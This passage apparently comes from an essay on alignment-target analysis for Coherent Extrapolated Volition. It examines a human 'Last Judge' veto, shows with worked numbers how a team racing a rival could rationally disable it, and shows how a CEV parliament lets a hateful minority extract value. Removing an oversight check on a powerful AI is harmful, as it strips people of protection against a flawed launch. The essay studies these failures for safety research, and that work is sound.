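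Even careful, sensible people may disable the switch, which makes this failure the hardest to prevent. Cederborg imagines a case in which the switch keeps stopping the launch, the team reasonably but wrongly concludes that it is broken, and a rival is about to launch something known to be far worse than extinction.

An example with invented numbers shows how reasonable the mistake can be. Before the first verdict, the team gives a 90 percent chance that all is well, with nine in ten of its designs good and the judge the better one from the table. It gives a 5 percent chance that the judge is broken and vetoes everything, and a 5 percent chance that all its own designs are bad. The judge then vetoes three designs in a row, which would almost never happen if all were well. The team should now think there is a 65 percent chance that the judge is broken and a 33 percent chance that all its designs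 are bad, so it ends up blaming the judge even though it allowed for its own incompetence.

If it now launches the latest design anyway, the chance of a good future is about 59 percent. That is far too low if stopping is worth 30 and a bad future is worth −900. But if the rival will otherwise create a future worth −900, stopping is also worth −900, and any chance of something better justifies the launch under the approval rule.

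Cederborg thinks the remedy is to find out in advance what is wrong with the proposed aims. A team that could see that its own aim was bad would at least look for another way to stop the rival, even one with serious drawbacks or little chance of success. He uses the analogy of seatbelts, brakes and a map of landmines, which are all useful but can't replace one another. A judge is still useful when people study an AI's aim, because that study may also fail to find the flaw in time.

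### A flaw that went unnoticed for years

One test case is Cederborg's objection to a version of CEV that settles disagreements with a parliament, in which a delegate for each person's extrapolated volition bargains with all the others. Bargaining requires a baseline, which is what each side can expect if the talks fail. In this version, one person drawn at random would become dictator. The lottery affects the bargain even if it never takes place, because every delegate compares each offer with it.

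Let an empty future be worth 0, Heaven 1 and Hell −100. Suppose 99 percent of people want Heaven for everybody, and 1 percent want Hell for everybody but themselves. If the talks fail, the lottery gives an ordinary person an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. That is worse than an empty future, so the ordinary delegates would give up the entire future to avoid the lottery, and the 1 percent can demand it.

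If the haters are a fraction t of the population, ordinary people can expect 1 − 101t from the lottery. With t at half a percent, this is about 0.5, so the haters can extract about half the value of the future. With t at a tenth of a percent, they can still extract about a tenth. A selfish 1 percent, who would take everything for themselves but wish nobody harm, can extract only about 1 percent, because the worst outcome they can threaten is worth 0 to the others. The haters' advantage comes from sincerely wanting to hurt people, since an AI that reads volitions accurately would recognize a bluff.

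The weight that the parliament gives to strong feelings was supposed to let a few people protect animals, but it also rewards hatred.

Cederborg and Chi discuss the parliament's history in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, a post that calls for more study of what AIs should aim at. Bostrom invented the parliament for one person who is unsure which ethical theory is true. Its delegates represented theories, and few people believe in theories that demand the greatest possible suffering for other theories. Among billions of people, some do want others to suffer, so the rule became dangerous when it was moved to that setting. Nobody noticed the danger for many years, although CEV was a fairly prominent proposal, and Cederborg and Chi see no reason to think that somebody was bound to.

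In the worst cases, a living judge would probably have quickly caught the flaw that readers of the proposal missed for years. Cederborg expects the fanatics to arrange the universe as their religion demands and to use part of it to punish heretics. An accurate preview would show people in agony, and the judge could return a 0 without knowing anything about bargaining baselines.

Milder cases would probably get past the judge. If the haters are one in a thousand people and take a tenth of everything in return for leaving the others alone, the preview shows a magnificent future in which a small sect owns many galaxies. The judge can compare this future with the present, but not with the one people would have had under a better rule. Nothing in the preview looks like a crime, and a judge chosen for tolerance would have particular reason to let the sect be.

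Even after a veto, the programmers would have had to guess what was wrong. They might blame the parliament and replace it with a voting rule in which an option wins if a majority prefers it to each alternative. Chi and Cederborg point out that under such a rule, if a united 51 percent mildly preferred to see the other 49 percent hurt, a powerful AI would hurt them as much as it could. The programmers' second attempt would then have a new form of the same flaw. Somebody who explains the flaw in public tells the programmers that the design fails and why, and also warns every other team. Chi and Cederborg believe that Yudkowsky's Arbital note about the flaw has probably removed most of the danger, since anyone who set out to build CEV would presumably read it first.

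In that 2023 note, Yudkowsky agrees that the flaw is reason enough not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the point and "scream about it" is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV," potentially including himself. This is a much stronger form of the argument about readiness. A judge who caught the flaw would have saved that launch, but by Yudkowsky's standard the team would have shown that it shouldn't be building CEV at all. The standard is demanding, because hindsight makes a flaw look easier to see than it was. But it explains the failure better than the lack of a judge does, since the problem was that intelligent people had read the proposal and found nothing wrong.

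### A project for later

Yudkowsky ends the note by conceding more broadly that attempting CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans," even with a long time to deliberate. By baseline humans he means people with ordinary, unenhanced intelligence, which would include the designers and any living judge.

The main text of the Arbital page postpones CEV until after a more limited first AI, for several reasons. An AI running CEV would act on its own, with no natural end to its task. Its goal refers to itself, since people's volitions help determine how the AI extrapolates them. Even the meaning of a phrase like "know more" depends on human judgement, so the builders would first need a system that can learn what people mean, and then have to run CEV on top of it. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would get all this right the first time.

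He makes a more general version of the point in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He fears that humanity will have to align a powerful AI on "the first critical try," with crude early methods. He does not claim that the task would be impossible with 100 years and unlimited retries, which is how science usually proceeds. A Last Judge is meant to allow a few retries by exposing some failures before they can kill anyone, but it can do this only for failures that appear in the preview.

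Postponing CEV also changes the judge's value. If an earlier AI has removed the threat from careless builders, a veto loses little beyond the time spent waiting. Suppose stopping is then worth 80 instead of 30. A wrongful veto loses 20 points instead of 70, and the designer who is 90 percent sure now gains from a good judge even if extinction is the worst that can happen. The team should also require more confidence before it launches. If a bad future is worth −900, the approval rule requires 98 percent confidence, and the better judge's approval raises the designer's confidence from 90 percent to 97.7, just short of the threshold.

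Chi and Cederborg warn that such a team may have less time than it expects. Those who control the first AI might be an unstable coalition of governments, or a majority whose views are losing ground. Even without an outside rival, they could feel pressure to settle the future before the coalition collapses or the next election. If the judge kept saying no, they would have the same motive to disable the veto as a team in a race.
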